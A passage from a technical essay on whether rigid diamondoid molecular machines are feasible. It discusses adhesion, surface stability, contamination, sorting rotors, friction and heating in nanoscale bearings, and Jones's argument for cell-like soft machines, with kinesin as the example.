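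Pressure may also make surfaces harder to separate. Chen, Vishnubhotla and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the pressure-dependence of work of adhesion in silicon-diamond contacts*, ran 77 adhesion tests inside an electron microscope and found that adhesion rose sevenfold as they pressed harder. *Covalent Bonding and Atomic-Level Plasticity Increase Adhesion in Silicon-Diamond Nanocontacts* attributes a similar rise partly to chemical bonds forming across the contact, in numbers that depended on the hydrogen coverage, the stress and chance. At low stress, the adhesion matched the van der Waals value. Silicon is more reactive than hydrogen-covered diamond, so two diamond parts should stick together less, but the surfaces of a machine designed to press molecules together may not always be lightly loaded.

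### Pulling apart and sliding

A wheel can turn in a bearing without separating from its housing. As it turns, each patch of surface moves away from one neighbour and towards another, so the total attraction hardly changes and the wheel can slide easily even when adhesion is strong.

In the calculation by Zilibotti and colleagues, pulling two hydrogen-covered faces apart took 8 thousandths of an electronvolt per repeating unit of the surface. Sliding one face over the other changed the energy by at most 4 thousandths, even in the worst case, with the two atomic patterns perfectly aligned. Zilibotti and Righi (2011), in *Ab initio calculation of the adhesion and ideal shear strength*, found that the energy needed to separate fully covered faces did not depend on their alignment, but the resistance to sliding depended on their atomic-scale roughness. Where coverage was incomplete, even dangling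 bonds too sparse to link the two surfaces raised the resistance to sliding a hundredfold.

Sliding parts also separates them with less force. Pulling the 10 nm squares straight apart takes about 60 nN. Pushing one sideways until it no longer overlaps the other takes the same energy but spreads it over 10 nm, so the force is only about 0.9 nN, ignoring friction (own calculation). A factory could slide finished blocks off their supports.

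Micromachine designers use small bumps to reduce contact between surfaces, and in theory the same method works for diamond. A single bump 1 nm square and 0.7 nm high would hold the rest of the two faces 1 nm apart and cut the attraction from 59 to about 2.2 nN (own calculation). It would also concentrate any load on a small area, where bonds are most likely to form. Adhesion therefore seems to seriously constrain shape and motion, but it probably doesn't rule out rigid molecular machinery.

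### Surfaces that rearrange

Cutting a crystal leaves its surface atoms with dangling bonds, and the atoms often shift into a new pattern that uses up these bonds, a process called surface reconstruction. On diamond's (001) face, neighbouring atoms pair up. Zhang and colleagues observed these pairs on both bare and hydrogen-covered samples, and found gaps on the bare surface where one or two pairs were missing. They calculated that the atoms in each bare pair are 0.139 nm apart, and that this distance increases to 0.155 nm as a silicon tip approaches. A reactive tool can therefore change the surface before the two have finished bonding.

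A very small part lacks the large interior that holds a flat crystal's surface in place. Latham, Jones and Briddon (1994) (not the Jones of *Soft Machines*) calculated that a ball of 100 carbon atoms cut from diamond, with no hydrogen on it, would collapse into a core of 20 atoms inside a shell of 80, like one hollow carbon cage inside another. This would reduce the number of dangling bonds from 60 to 20. They also found that hydrogen stabilised the diamond form.

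In *Structural and Electronic Properties of Isolated Nanodiamonds*, Raty and Galli (2004) simulated bare nanodiamonds of 147 and 275 atoms and found that a curved, graphite-like layer formed spontaneously over a diamond core at room temperature. They call the result "bucky-diamond", and X-ray measurements on soot containing tiny diamonds are consistent with this structure. A gear tooth that changed in this way would no longer have the shape or surface its designer intended.

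Whether a bare diamond nanoparticle keeps its structure depends on its shape as well as its size. Foresight Institute's *Theoretical work establishes structural stability of nanoscale diamond structures* summarises calculations by Denis Tarasov, Freitas and colleagues. Bare octahedra up to 2 nm across rearranged, but bare blocks with different crystal faces kept the diamond pattern once they were larger than 1 nm. Fully hydrogen-covered particles of both shapes stayed intact. At least three neighbouring hydrogens could come off without disturbing the carbon beneath, even on the face most prone to turn into graphite. This is encouraging for positional assembly, which has to expose only a few atoms at a time.

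These are simple, compact shapes. Designs for molecular machine parts often have odd shapes and strained bonds, as Jones pointed out on Soft Machines. He added that ordinary modelling software treats a structure as stable if every bond is satisfied and none is too distorted. The Nanofactory Collaboration agrees that such software cannot establish whether the parts would be stable, and calls for quantum calculations on the actual parts.

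### Stable or merely long-lived

The most stable form of a structure is the one with the lowest free energy. A metastable structure has a higher free energy but lasts because an energy barrier keeps it from changing. Diamond is metastable at ordinary pressure, and it lasts even though graphite is the more stable form of carbon.

The distinction is needed to interpret an apparently alarming result from Raty and Galli. They calculated that somewhere between 2 and 3 nm, a bare particle with a graphite-like shell becomes more stable than a hydrogen-covered one, almost regardless of how much hydrogen is available. They extrapolated this crossover from smaller particles, the largest only about 1.4 nm across (own calculation). The calculations by Tarasov and colleagues stop just short of the 2 to 3 nm range. *Stability of Nanodiamond* also allows that a hydrogen-covered particle may have slightly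 more energy than a bare one.

A machine part needs only to last, and a hydrogen coating is very hard to remove. Zhang and colleagues heated a hydrogen-covered crystal to 1,040 K in a vacuum for two and a half hours without removing the hydrogen, and had to reach 1,290 K to clear it. If each atom has 10¹³ chances to escape every second, the hydrogen's survival at 1,040 K implies a barrier of roughly 3.5 eV. With that barrier, the coating would last longer than the age of the universe at 300 K (own calculation).

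A lower barrier would be enough. The outside of Drexler's arm would have about 170,000 surface sites. For a 99% chance that none of them rearranged in ten years, every site would need a barrier of at least 1.7 eV at 300 K, or 2.3 eV at the 400 K that Goddard's simulated gear reached (own calculations). Flat, hydrogen-covered diamond has barriers well above these values. A strained corner or a half-finished edge might not, and one weak enough site would bring the chance below 99%.

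Experiments confirm that heat changes small diamonds. *Oxygen hole doping of nanodiamond* describes particles, made in explosions, that formed islands of graphene when heated to 750 °C in a vacuum. The flat crystal kept its hydrogen at a similar temperature, but the particles had different surfaces, so the two results are hard to compare.

Rubbing can also strip a surface. *Origin of Ultralow Friction and Wear in Ultrananocrystalline Diamond* (Konicek, Grierson and colleagues, 2008) reports almost no conversion to graphite-like bonding in rubbed diamond films, except for less than a single layer of atoms under high load in dry air. In ordinary air, water reacts with worn spots and covers them again. Zilibotti and colleagues note that in a vacuum, diamond's friction can rise by two or three orders of magnitude, with severe wear. A machine kept in a vacuum to protect its reactive tools would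 therefore lack the molecules that repair worn bearings.

### One stray molecule

Any stray molecule could react with a reactive tool tip or the bare spot it works on. Zilibotti and colleagues found that a bare (001) surface was never the most stable form when hydrogen, oxygen or water was available. How quickly the surface reacts depends on the molecule.

Tran and Righi (2022), in *Ab initio insights into the interaction mechanisms between H2, H2O, and O2*, calculated the barriers for these molecules to split and bond to three bare diamond faces. On the (001) face, the barrier is 1.45 eV for hydrogen and 0.38 eV for water, but only 0.02 eV for oxygen, which is less than kT. At room temperature, a hydrogen molecule resting on this face would take thousands of years to react (own calculation), so hydrogen gas could not be relied on to repair worn bearings, and a tool would have to put the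 hydrogen back.

On the (001) face, oxygen can break the bond between two paired carbon atoms and attach to both. Removing one of those carbons together with its oxygen takes 3.24 eV, so the defect is permanent at room temperature. The Nanofactory Collaboration calls the (110) face the best-known surface that does not reconstruct when bare, but Tran and Righi found that it binds all three molecules most strongly as they arrive. Once oxygen has split there, it can pull a carbon atom partly out of the surface. The barrier is only 0.64 eV, so this takes a few milliseconds at 300 K (own calculation).

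The Nanofactory Collaboration estimates that in a typical ultra-high vacuum, an exposed reactive site survives about 1,000 seconds before a stray molecule hits it. Drexler's arm could perform a billion operations in that time. The Collaboration adds that a box of 10,000 cubic micrometres at that pressure would contain far less than one stray molecule. The average is in fact about a third of a molecule, but a box one micrometre across would almost always be empty (own calculations).

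Starting with an empty cavity is therefore easier than keeping it empty, because a molecule that gets in has no way out. A single oxygen molecule in a cavity 100 nm across would strike any given surface atom about 7,000 times a second. A designer could leave a patch of bare diamond in the cavity as a trap, much as vacuum engineers use reactive metals to capture gas. A patch of 1,000 square nanometres would be about 16,000 times more likely to catch the molecule than any one tool tip (own calculations). But walls, seals and tool handles may release more molecules, and the trap would eventually fill.

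### Letting the feedstock in

A factory has to take in raw material and send out products. Jones observes that anyone who has worked with vacuum systems knows the connections to the outside cause all the problems. Freitas and Merkle describe Drexler's 1992 design as taking in small organic molecules from a solution through a mechanism that sorts and orients them.

The central component is the sorting rotor, a disk with about a dozen pockets around its rim, each of which fits one kind of molecule. A pocket picks up a molecule from the solution and carries it round to the inside, where a rod pushes it out. Freitas gives a size of about 7 × 14 × 14 nm, some 100,000 atoms, and a rate of a million molecules a second. Drexler proposed using rotors in series to purify the supply in stages and bring contaminants below one part in 10¹⁵.

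Jones objects that the main evidence for such devices comes from the pumps in cell membranes, which work because they are flexible and are selective only statistically. A calcium pump distinguishes calcium from sodium fairly well, and a cell can tolerate the pump's errors. A sealed factory would have to exclude water and oxygen with very high efficiency. Jones asks for a rigid design that does so with 100% efficiency.

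No device at room temperature can meet that standard, but statistical selectivity does not by itself rule a device out. If a pocket binds its target more strongly than water by an energy E, it can favour the target by a factor of up to e^(E/kT). A factor of 1,000 requires 7 kT, which is less than the energy of one typical hydrogen bond. Five such stages would give a factor of 10¹⁵ if they failed independently (own calculation).

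The weak assumption is that the stages filter independently, since a molecule that closely resembles the target may pass every stage for the same reason that it passed the first. Freitas mentions that water molecules are found inside the water-repelling cavities of proteins, and suggests that rotors may need channels to drain solvent away. Water that travelled in the pocket alongside the target would get through a cascade of identical rotors. It could also leak around the rim, where the rotor needs enough clearance to turn. Freitas also reports an objection that most substances in blood would turn solid once they lost their solvent, so some systems might need liquid inside.

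The required purity depends on the use. Freitas argues that a contaminant fraction below 10⁻¹⁰ is enough for a one-cubic-micrometre medical device, because the device can hold only about 10¹⁰ small molecules. In a factory with a continuous supply, a rotor that achieved this purity would let through a stray molecule about every three hours. If each one spoiled a single operation, contamination would cause 100,000 times as many errors as Drexler estimates for the arm. At a contaminant fraction of 10⁻¹⁵, a stray molecule would arrive about every 30 years (own calculations).

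Nobody has built a sorting rotor, and Jones describes the version in *Nanosystems* as a rough sketch. Specifying every atom of a design and calculating its leak rates for water and oxygen would test the idea long before anyone could build a rotor.

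## Friction and heat in moving parts

A sorting rotor has to turn continually against a housing a few tenths of a nanometre away, and a factory would contain enormous numbers of such sliding surfaces. Each converts some of its driving energy into heat.

In ordinary machines, friction comes largely from rough spots that catch, bend and break off. Atomically smooth parts have no such spots, and *Transport Phenomena In Nanomechanical Systems For Molecular Manufacturing* attributes their friction to vibrations caused by sliding and straining. On Soft Machines, Jones questioned whether "friction" is a useful concept for parts so small. In his view, energy leaks from the motion that drives the machine into the random vibration of heat.

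A moving part can sometimes recover the energy it uses to overcome a resisting force. The single-bond diamond rotor that Hogg and colleagues simulated has to cross three small energy barriers in each turn, which takes 2.5 × 10⁻²¹ J, or 0.6 kT, but it can recover that energy on the way down. At the simulated speed, friction dissipated only 1.5 × 10⁻²³ J per turn, less than a hundredth as much.

### How motion becomes heat

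Moving parts waste the most energy when an atom catches on its neighbours. Singer (1994), in *Friction and energy dissipation at the atomic scale*, describes a model in which an atom on a spring moves across a row of fixed atoms. If the row holds the atom strongly, the spring stretches until the atom snaps forward. The spring's energy becomes vibration, which spreads into the solid as heat. If the row holds the atom weakly or the spring is stiff, the atom moves smoothly over each bump and returns on the way down the energy it took on the way up.

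For evenly spaced bumps of height V₀ and spacing a, the atom moves smoothly if its spring has a stiffness of at least

k_s = 2π²V₀/a²

Zilibotti and colleagues calculated worst-case energy bumps of 4 thousandths of an electronvolt per repeating unit for hydrogen-covered diamond. To slide over bumps of this size without catching, a surface atom must be held with a stiffness of only about 0.2 N/m. Its bonds are far stiffer than that, so single atoms should not catch under a light load. A whole surface can still catch, because if two 10 nm squares have perfectly aligned atomic patterns, the forces from about 780 units add up and the required stiffness rises to about 160 N/m. Drexler's arm, with a stiffness of 25 N/m, would drag such a square along in jerks and could lose over 100 kT in each jerk (own calculations).

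Slowing down does not reduce the energy lost in each jerk. Shaking the surfaces can help by nudging them past the bumps. Foresight Institute's *towards frictionless nanomachines* reports that researchers at the University of Basel cut the friction between a microscope tip and a salt crystal a hundredfold by applying a small vibrating force at right angles to the surface.

Moving parts lose energy to sound waves even when their surfaces never catch on each other. Heat fills every solid with these waves, whose quantum units are called phonons. A wave that crosses from a moving part into a stationary one carries away a little forward momentum, which waves crossing the other way don't replace. This slows the moving part, much as a layer of gas slows when it exchanges molecules with a stationary layer. The drag is proportional to speed, so the heat produced each second is proportional to the square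 of the speed.

In *Mechanism of friction in rotating carbon nanotube bearings*, Cook, Buehler and Spakovszky (2012) simulated one carbon nanotube turning inside another. Friction rose in proportion to speed between 25 and 250 billion turns a second, and in proportion to temperature between 150 and 450 K. The lost energy went into vibrations over a wide range of frequencies, and no single vibration was responsible for the friction.

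The simple rule can fail at very high speeds. In *Giant Wave-Drag Enhancement of Friction in Sliding Carbon Nanotubes*, Tangney, Cohen and Louie (2006) simulated sliding tubes and found sharp peaks in friction when the sliding speed was close to the speed of certain phonons. They compare this to the extra drag on an aircraft near the speed of sound. *Phononic frictional losses of a particle crossing a crystal* (2025) also treats fast, weakly coupled sliding separately from slow sliding. Sound travels through diamond at about 10,000 m/s, so a bearing sliding at 1 m/s is probably much too slow to show these effects.

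Parts that bend repeatedly lose energy even if nothing touches them. Squeezing a solid warms it slightly and stretching cools it. In a bending beam, some heat flows from the squeezed side to the stretched side, and the beam does not recover that energy when it straightens. Diamond expands so little when warmed that this effect can dissipate at most about 0.05% of the stored energy in each cycle (own calculation from textbook values). Strain also shifts the frequencies of the vibrations already present, and those vibrations then exchange energy. Jones points out that energy leaks this way whenever bonds stretch too far to behave like ideal springs. Stiff parts under light loads should lose the least energy.

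### Superlubricity and what destroys it

Two crystals slide most easily when their atomic patterns do not match. Some atoms are then climbing bumps while others are descending, so the forces on them nearly cancel, an effect called structural superlubricity. When the patterns match, every atom climbs at once, and the resistance grows in proportion to the contact area.

According to Freitas and Merkle, Richard Feynman suggested running small bearings dry in 1959, and Drexler analysed in 1987 how a bearing's symmetry could keep its static friction low. If a shaft has 9 ridges and its sleeve has 14, for example, the ridges never all line up at once, so the shaft meets 126 tiny barriers to rotation per turn instead of a few large ones.

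The best evidence that superlubricity can persist in a large contact comes from graphite. In *Observation of robust macroscale structural superlubricity*, Han, Peng and colleagues (2026) peeled squares of single-crystal graphite up to 0.2 mm across from a larger film and set them on another graphite crystal, turned out of alignment with it. A glass ball pressed each square down while a stage moved the crystal beneath it at 10 micrometres per second, apparently at room temperature. For a square 0.1 mm across under a load of 0.5 newtons, the friction force was about 5 micronewtons, or 510 pascals averaged over the contact. The force hardly changed as the load rose from 1 millinewton to 0.5 newtons. Graphite on molybdenum disulphide, another layered crystal, gave about 150 pascals.

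Han and colleagues also destroyed the effect by rotating the same squares, which then locked so firmly that the ball could no longer move them. A flat slider that is free to twist can therefore seize. A shaft in a sleeve cannot twist into alignment this way if the sleeve holds it straight.

Friction at edges is harder to avoid because atoms there have fewer neighbours and move more freely, and the forces on them don't cancel. *A Thermodynamic-Limit Pinning Criterion for Two-Dimensional Structural Superlubricity* (2026) notes that edges, defects and boundaries between crystal grains can keep causing friction even when the forces cancel in the interior. In the graphite experiments, friction grew as roughly the 0.39 power of the area, so smaller contacts had more friction per unit area. Extending that trend to a 10 nm square gives about 40 megapascals, nearly 80,000 times the figure for the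 0.1 mm square (own calculation). The trend may well not hold so far outside the measured range, but flat sliding blocks look riskier than rotating bearings. Cook and colleagues studied rotating tubes partly because the tubes' edges have little effect on one another.

A contaminant as small as one chemical group can increase friction. Singer reviews simulations by Judith Harrison and colleagues in which two hydrogen-covered diamond faces slid easily along the channels between rows of hydrogen atoms. Replacing two of the hydrogens with methyl groups (one carbon and three hydrogen atoms each) raised the friction about tenfold. The methyl groups were too big for the channels and turned like turnstiles as the faces slid.

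Very large surfaces can also stretch until patches of them match. Theory puts the size at which this begins at

D = G·a/τ

where G is the material's resistance to shear, a is the spacing of its atoms and τ is the strongest sideways stress between the surfaces. For graphite, D is 1 to 2 micrometres, yet the squares that Han and colleagues tested stayed slippery at more than a hundred times that size. For diamond with τ as high as 1 gigapascal, D would be about 125 nm, still much larger than a 10 nm bearing (own calculation). Uneven loading need not be a problem either, as the title of *Nonuniform pressure helps structural superlubricity* (2026) indicates.

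### Drexler's estimate and its critics

In *Nanosystems*, Drexler divided the drag on a bearing into several kinds of phonon scattering, along with losses from cyclic strain. Freitas uses a simple formula of the same kind for sliding blocks in a nanorobot:

P = c·S·v²

Here P is the power lost, S is the sliding area, v is the speed and c is a drag coefficient, which he sets at 400 kg/(m²·s). A square metre of sliding surface would produce 400 watts of heat at 1 m/s, but only 0.04 watts at 1 cm/s. The friction stress is c·v, or 400 pascals at 1 m/s. If every sound wave crossed the interface freely, the coefficient for diamond would be several thousand, so the value of 400 holds only if the weak contact between the surfaces reflects most of them (own estimate).

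Freitas's later *Nanomedicine, Volume IIA* quotes a total frictional loss of about 0.1 picowatts (a picowatt is a trillionth of a watt) for Drexler's whole arm when it moves unloaded at 1 cm/s. At a million operations a second, that is about 24 kT per operation, a sixth of the energy needed to break one carbon–carbon bond (own calculation).

Jones objected on Soft Machines that where direct comparison is possible, the friction estimates in *Nanosystems* are "much too low". He cited diamond simulations that Harrison's group published in 1992. According to Singer, two hydrogen-covered (111) faces, another of diamond's common crystal faces, slid over each other in these simulations at 50 or 100 m/s under pressures of up to 20 gigapascals. In the direction where hydrogen atoms met head-on, the friction coefficient at 300 K and 3 gigapascals was 0.15. That corresponds to a friction stress of 450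 megapascals, which is 11,000 to 22,000 times the 20 to 40 kilopascals that the formula predicts at those speeds (own calculations).

Those surfaces were mirror images with fully matching patterns, an arrangement bearing designers try to avoid. The pressure was also extreme. By comparison, the average pressure on a bearing with 100 square nanometres of surface and a load of one nanonewton is only 10 megapascals, although adhesion may add a few hundred more if the surfaces are very close (own calculations). At the lowest loads, Harrison's group found almost no friction even between matching faces, and friction was about ten times lower throughout in the easier sliding direction. Their high-load simulations involved catching and slipping, which the phonon formula leaves out, so they show what happens when a bearing leaves the smooth regime but provide little evidence on whether 400 is the right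 coefficient within it.

Jones's wider point has more support from experiments. *Atomic-Scale Friction on Diamond* (Gao, Cannara and colleagues, 2007) compared simulations of diamond with measurements from microscope tips dragged without wear over single crystal grains. The friction stress between diamond and a hydrocarbon-coated tip is typically 100 to 500 megapascals. The coatings are disordered, unlike the surfaces of a designed bearing, but ordinary diamond contacts do not become superlubric on their own.

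### Nanotubes, krypton and graphite

Nested carbon nanotubes are the closest existing objects to Drexler's bearings. Foresight Institute's *Low-Friction Nanoscale Linear Bearings* (2000) reports that John Cumings and Alex Zettl had made a sliding bearing from them, and that a commentary in the journal that published their work credited Drexler with foreseeing the technique. Measurements of rotating tubes are scarce, and Cook and colleagues could compare their simulations with only one measurement.

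Published simulations of friction between tubes give values that differ by as much as eight orders of magnitude. Cook and colleagues found that differences in method caused much of the disagreement. Some studies had calculated the recoverable force between tubes and called it friction. Among studies that simulated rotating tubes, values differed by three orders of magnitude. One common way of controlling temperature added false drag and raised the apparent friction tenfold. With consistent methods, four kinds of simulation agreed to within a factor of ten.

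Hogg and colleagues reached a similar result by a different method. The random kicks that make a rotor's speed fluctuate also slow it down, so they could calculate the drag from the size of the fluctuations. For a nanotube 5 nm long around a slightly narrower one, their result converts to a coefficient of about 200 kg/(m²·s), half Freitas's figure (own calculation). Their single-bond rotor had 120 times less drag than the nanotubes at the same rotation speed, because it has no sliding surfaces.

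An older kind of experiment tests phonon drag more directly. Singer describes work by Jacqueline Krim's group, which let gases such as krypton condense in a layer one atom thick on the gold surface of a vibrating quartz crystal. The layer slipped as the crystal shook, with friction proportional to speed, and took some nanoseconds to come to rest relative to the gold. For a krypton layer and a slip time of 1 to 10 nanoseconds, the drag coefficient is between 100 and 1,000 kg/(m²·s) (own calculation). Freitas's value of 400 is in the middle of this range. The films were cold, and the gold's electrons add drag that diamond would not have, but the experiments measured real sliding at about 0.1 m/s.

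| Contact | Speed | Pressure | Friction stress | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching diamond faces, simulated | 50–100 m/s | 3 GPa | 450 MPa | 20–40 kPa |
| Nested nanotubes, simulated | 40 m/s | No outside load | 8 kPa | 15 kPa |
| Krypton layer on gold, measured | 0.1 m/s | No outside load | 10–100 Pa | 40 Pa |
| Mismatched graphite, measured | 10 µm/s | 50 MPa average | 510 Pa | 0.004 Pa |

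*Own conversions from results given by Singer, Hogg and colleagues, and Han and colleagues. The prediction uses Freitas's coefficient of 400 kg/(m²·s).*

The graphite result is more than 100,000 times higher than the formula predicts. But the formula predicts almost no friction at such a low speed, and edges or defects can add friction that does not vanish as sliding slows. Han and colleagues used only one speed, so their results cannot separate this friction from phonon drag. If the 510 pascals stayed constant as speed increased, phonon drag would exceed it above about 1.3 m/s (own calculation). A slow machine should therefore have more friction than Freitas's formula predicts, even with excellent surfaces.

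Clean, mismatched surfaces under light loads give roughly the drag the formula predicts at moderate and high speeds, but nobody has tested the formula on a diamondoid bearing.

### From one bearing to a cubic centimetre

Suppose every 10,000 cubic nanometres of a machine contains one bearing with 100 square nanometres of sliding surface. A cubic centimetre then holds 10¹⁷ bearings with a total sliding area of 10 square metres. By Freitas's formula, each bearing produces 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ watts of heat at 1 cm/s and 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ watts at 1 m/s.

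| Friction assumed | Heat per cm³ at 1 cm/s | Heat per cm³ at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Freitas's coefficient, 400 kg/(m²·s) | 0.4 W | 4,000 W |
| Nested nanotubes, 200 kg/(m²·s) | 0.2 W | 2,000 W |
| Mismatched graphite, constant 510 Pa | 51 W | 5,100 W |
| Matching diamond, constant 450 MPa | 45 million W | 4.5 billion W |

*Own calculations for 10 square metres of sliding surface. The two constant stresses assume that friction does not change with speed.*

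How hot the machine gets depends on how the heat escapes. If a cube of side L produces heat evenly at a rate q per unit volume and its faces stay at a fixed temperature, its centre is hotter than its faces by

ΔT ≈ 0.056·q·L²/κ

where κ is the thermal conductivity. Solid diamond conducts heat extremely well, at about 2,000 W/(m·K), but gaps and weak contacts between moving parts would block much of the flow. With an assumed conductivity of 10 W/(m·K), the centre of a one-centimetre cube would warm by 0.2 K at 1 cm/s and by about 2,200 K at 1 m/s. The higher figure is a sign of failure, since the machine would not survive it. With the friction measured for graphite, even 1 cm/s would bring a rise of 29 K (own calculations).

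A designer could reduce the heating by sliding parts more slowly, making the machine smaller or adding coolant. In the first case, keeping the rise to 20 K would limit sliding to about 9 cm/s. A cube one millimetre across would warm by only 22 K at 1 m/s, because the temperature rise depends on the square of the size. Coolant flowing through the machine would help more. According to Rintamaki, one of the headline claims of *Nanosystems* is that a cubic centimetre could shed about 100,000 watts at 300 K. If that is right, bearings that follow Freitas's formula could slide at up to 5 m/s (own calculations).

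Drexler's arm is a harder case than the sample bearing because it has several sliding interfaces in a small volume. *Nanomedicine, Volume IIA* gives the arm a power density of 10⁹ watts per cubic metre at 1 cm/s. A solid cubic centimetre of working arms would produce 1,000 watts, but a single sheet 100 nm thick would produce 100 watts per square metre, about a tenth of the power in strong sunlight (own calculations). Spreading the arms out in layers therefore matters more than small improvements to their bearings.

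### How heat spoils positioning

Excess heat makes every earlier check harder to pass. If friction warms Drexler's arm from 300 to 400 K, its thermal displacement grows by only 15%, but the arm's chance of being more than 0.1 nm off target rises from 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, a nearly 2,000-fold increase. An unwanted reaction with a barrier of 1.3 eV becomes almost 300,000 times faster (own calculations).

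Uneven heating also moves parts out of place. A diamond arm 100 nm long grows by about 0.01 nm when it warms by 100 K (own calculation). A controller can correct for steady warming, but not for unpredictable temperature changes as neighbouring machines start and stop.

Friction rises with temperature, so a hot machine produces more heat, which makes it hotter. If drag grows in proportion to absolute temperature, as Cook and colleagues found for nanotubes, a machine that would otherwise warm by 20 K warms by about 21 K, and one that would otherwise warm by several hundred degrees never reaches a steady temperature (own calculations, assuming fixed conductivity). In Cook and colleagues' simulations at the highest speed, tubes with no way to shed heat warmed by 280 K in a single run. Jones expected local heating to threaten the chemical stability of machine parts, and his concern looks justified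 at high power densities.

### Whether friction forbids the machines or slows them

Friction would rule out rigid molecular machines only if it caused a loss that slowing down could not reduce. Running a machine ten times slower cuts the energy it loses to phonon drag in each operation by a factor of ten. The loss from catching and slipping depends much less on speed. At a friction stress of 450 megapascals, a bearing with 100 square nanometres of surface loses about 110,000 kT every 10 nm, however slowly it moves. If placing each atom required one such movement, making a kilogram of diamond would take about 6,000 kilowatt-hours (own calculation). That is a very large amount of energy but not an impossible one, and wear would probably stop the machine first.

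Friction therefore rules out these machines only if real diamondoid parts cannot stay smooth and clean, with their crystal patterns out of alignment. Even Jones expects clean diamond to have very low friction by everyday standards, particularly when the patterns are unrelated. The graphite, krypton and nanotube results give no reason to think that friction rules out such machines in general.

The claim that friction limits speed and power density has much better support. *Nanosystems* assumes a power density of about 10¹² watts per cubic metre, or a million watts per cubic centimetre, for its mechanical computer, according to *Nanomedicine, Volume IIA*. This is ten times what the cooling system in *Nanosystems* could remove, so working parts could fill at most a tenth of the space (own calculation).

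Manufacturing has a larger margin for friction. With one operation per atom and the quoted losses for the arm, friction would add about 5 megajoules to the energy needed to make a kilogram of diamond, or 500 watts if production took three hours. If the true drag were a thousand times higher, a factory with the same arms and the same 500 watts for friction would have to run about 32 times slower, taking nearly four days per kilogram (own calculations).

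## Whether nanoscale machines must work as cells do

Eric Drexler argues that cells prove molecular machines are possible. Richard Jones agrees, but points out that the machines in cells are soft, work in water and rely on random motion. He thinks engineers should copy these features instead of scaling down gears and arms.

### Jones's argument

Jones set out the reasoning in a 2005 debate at the University of Nottingham. Ordinary machines obey Newton's law, in which force equals mass times acceleration. For a protein in water at 300 K, mass hardly matters, and the useful equation is

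force = γv + a random force

where v is the protein's speed and γ measures the drag of the water. A protein 5 nm wide has a typical thermal speed of about 7 m/s, but drag would stop it within 0.015 nm, a tenth of a bond length. Collisions with water molecules keep it moving, constantly changing its direction (own calculation).

Small parts also tend to stick together, but Jones argues that cells use all these conditions to their advantage.

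They use random motion for transport. Over time t, a drifting particle typically moves a distance x along a given line, where

t = x²/2D and D = kT/(6πηa)

Here D is the diffusion coefficient, η is the viscosity of the liquid and a is the particle's radius. For a protein 5 nm wide in water, D is about 10⁻¹⁰ square metres per second, so diffusing 10 nm takes about half a microsecond. In the crowded interior of a cell it would take roughly ten times longer (own calculation). The protein needs no motor or track, but the time it takes grows with the square of the distance.

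| Distance | Protein drifting in water | Motor protein at 800 nm/s |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nm | 0.5 microseconds | 13 milliseconds |
| 1 micrometre | 5 milliseconds | 1.3 seconds |
| 0.1 mm | 48 seconds | 2 minutes |
| 1 cm | 6 days | 3.5 hours |

*Own calculations. The motor's speed is that of kinesin, and the times assume that it never falls off its track.*

Cells use both random motion and stickiness in self-assembly. Molecules with sticky patches collide until matching patches meet, and weak bonds let mismatched molecules separate and collide again. Jones emphasises that the molecules themselves must carry all the information needed to build the structure.

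Flexibility lets molecules do work by changing shape. Only weak forces hold a soft molecule in shape, so a small change in its surroundings can reshape it. Jones gives the example of acidic polymer chains attached to a surface, which collapse in acid and stretch out when the liquid becomes less acidic. In muscle, he says, collisions with water provide the motion that changes the working protein's shape.

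He concludes that engineers should work "with the grain" of nanoscale physics. In Physics World, he recommends either taking parts from living cells or applying the same principles to synthetic materials, and calls Drexler's approach the least likely to succeed.

In *The future of nanotechnology; Drexler and Jones exchange letters*, Jones accepted that Drexler knows about effects such as Brownian motion, but objected that Drexler tries to engineer around them where cells use them. David Goodsell, reviewing Jones's book *Soft Machines* in American Scientist (2005), attributes a broader criticism to Jones, that Drexler-style nanotechnology ignores Brownian motion. That would be unfair to *Nanosystems*, which has a chapter on thermal motion.

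### Why random motion needs fuel

A motor protein in water receives far more energy from collisions than from its fuel. *Brownian Motors* (Astumian and Hänggi, 2002) estimates that heat passes back and forth between the protein and the water at about 10⁻⁸ watts, while the fuel supplies 10⁻¹⁷ to 10⁻¹⁶ watts. But heat alone cannot drive the motor, because the second law of thermodynamics forbids extracting work from random motion at a single temperature.

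A particle jostled by heat does not drift in one direction along a sawtooth track, even though each tooth has a steep side and a gentle side. The chance of crossing a peak depends on the energy needed to reach the top. In a repeating track that energy is the same from either side, so the particle crosses in both directions equally often, as the second law of thermodynamics requires. A latch that blocked backward movement would not produce a drift either, because heat would shake the latch open too.

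The particle can make progress if something switches the track on and off. With the track on, the particle sits in a valley close to the peak on its steep side. With the track off, it is equally likely to diffuse in either direction. When the track comes back on, the particle is more likely to have passed the nearby peak than the distant one, so on average it moves towards the nearby one. The particle is often partway up a slope when the track comes back on, and this is how energy enters the system.

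In a Brownian motor, random motion moves the particle and fuel makes one direction more likely. For a molecule-sized particle on a track that switches a thousand times a second, Astumian and Hänggi estimate a speed of about a micrometre per second and a stopping force of about 10 piconewtons (pN, thousandths of a nanonewton). Motor proteins have similar speeds and stopping forces.

### How kinesin walks

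Kinesin is a protein that hauls cargo around the cell along tracks called microtubules. Its two "heads" grip the track in turn, and it advances 8 nm per step. It moves at about 800 nm per second and covers about a micrometre before falling off (Xie 2025, *An Overview of Contrasting Experimental Results on Dynamics of Kinesin-1 Molecular Motors*).

Kinesin's fuel is ATP, the molecule that powers most work in cells. *Nonequilibrium Energetics of Molecular Motor Kinesin* (2017) puts the energy from one ATP molecule at about 85 × 10⁻²¹ J, or 21 kT, while *Kinesin and the Crooks fluctuation theorem* (2008) uses 25 kT. The value depends on the concentrations of ATP and its products.

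A step begins with one head bound to the track and the other hanging loose, unable to bind. When ATP attaches to the bound head, a short flexible strand called the neck linker folds against that head, and the loose head becomes free to move to a binding site. The folded strand makes the site in front easier to reach than the one behind. The loose head reaches the front site by random motion in about a microsecond and binds. The rear head then splits its ATP, detaches and becomes the new loose head. At 100 steps a second, the random motion takes up about a ten-thousandth of the cycle (own calculation).

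Researchers disagree about how much the neck linker contributes to kinesin's step. In some models its folding drives the step, but Xie favours a model in which random motion produces most of the movement and the neck linker assists.

Karnawat, Toleikis and colleagues (2026), in *ATPγS substantially defeats the biasing mechanism for kinesin steps*, measured thousands of steps while holding kinesin's cargo back with a laser. At loads below 2 pN, kinesin took about 100 forward steps per backward step. This ratio fell exponentially as the load increased.

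| Load (pN) | Forward steps per backward step | Average wait before a forward step | Net work per ATP |
|---|---|---|---|
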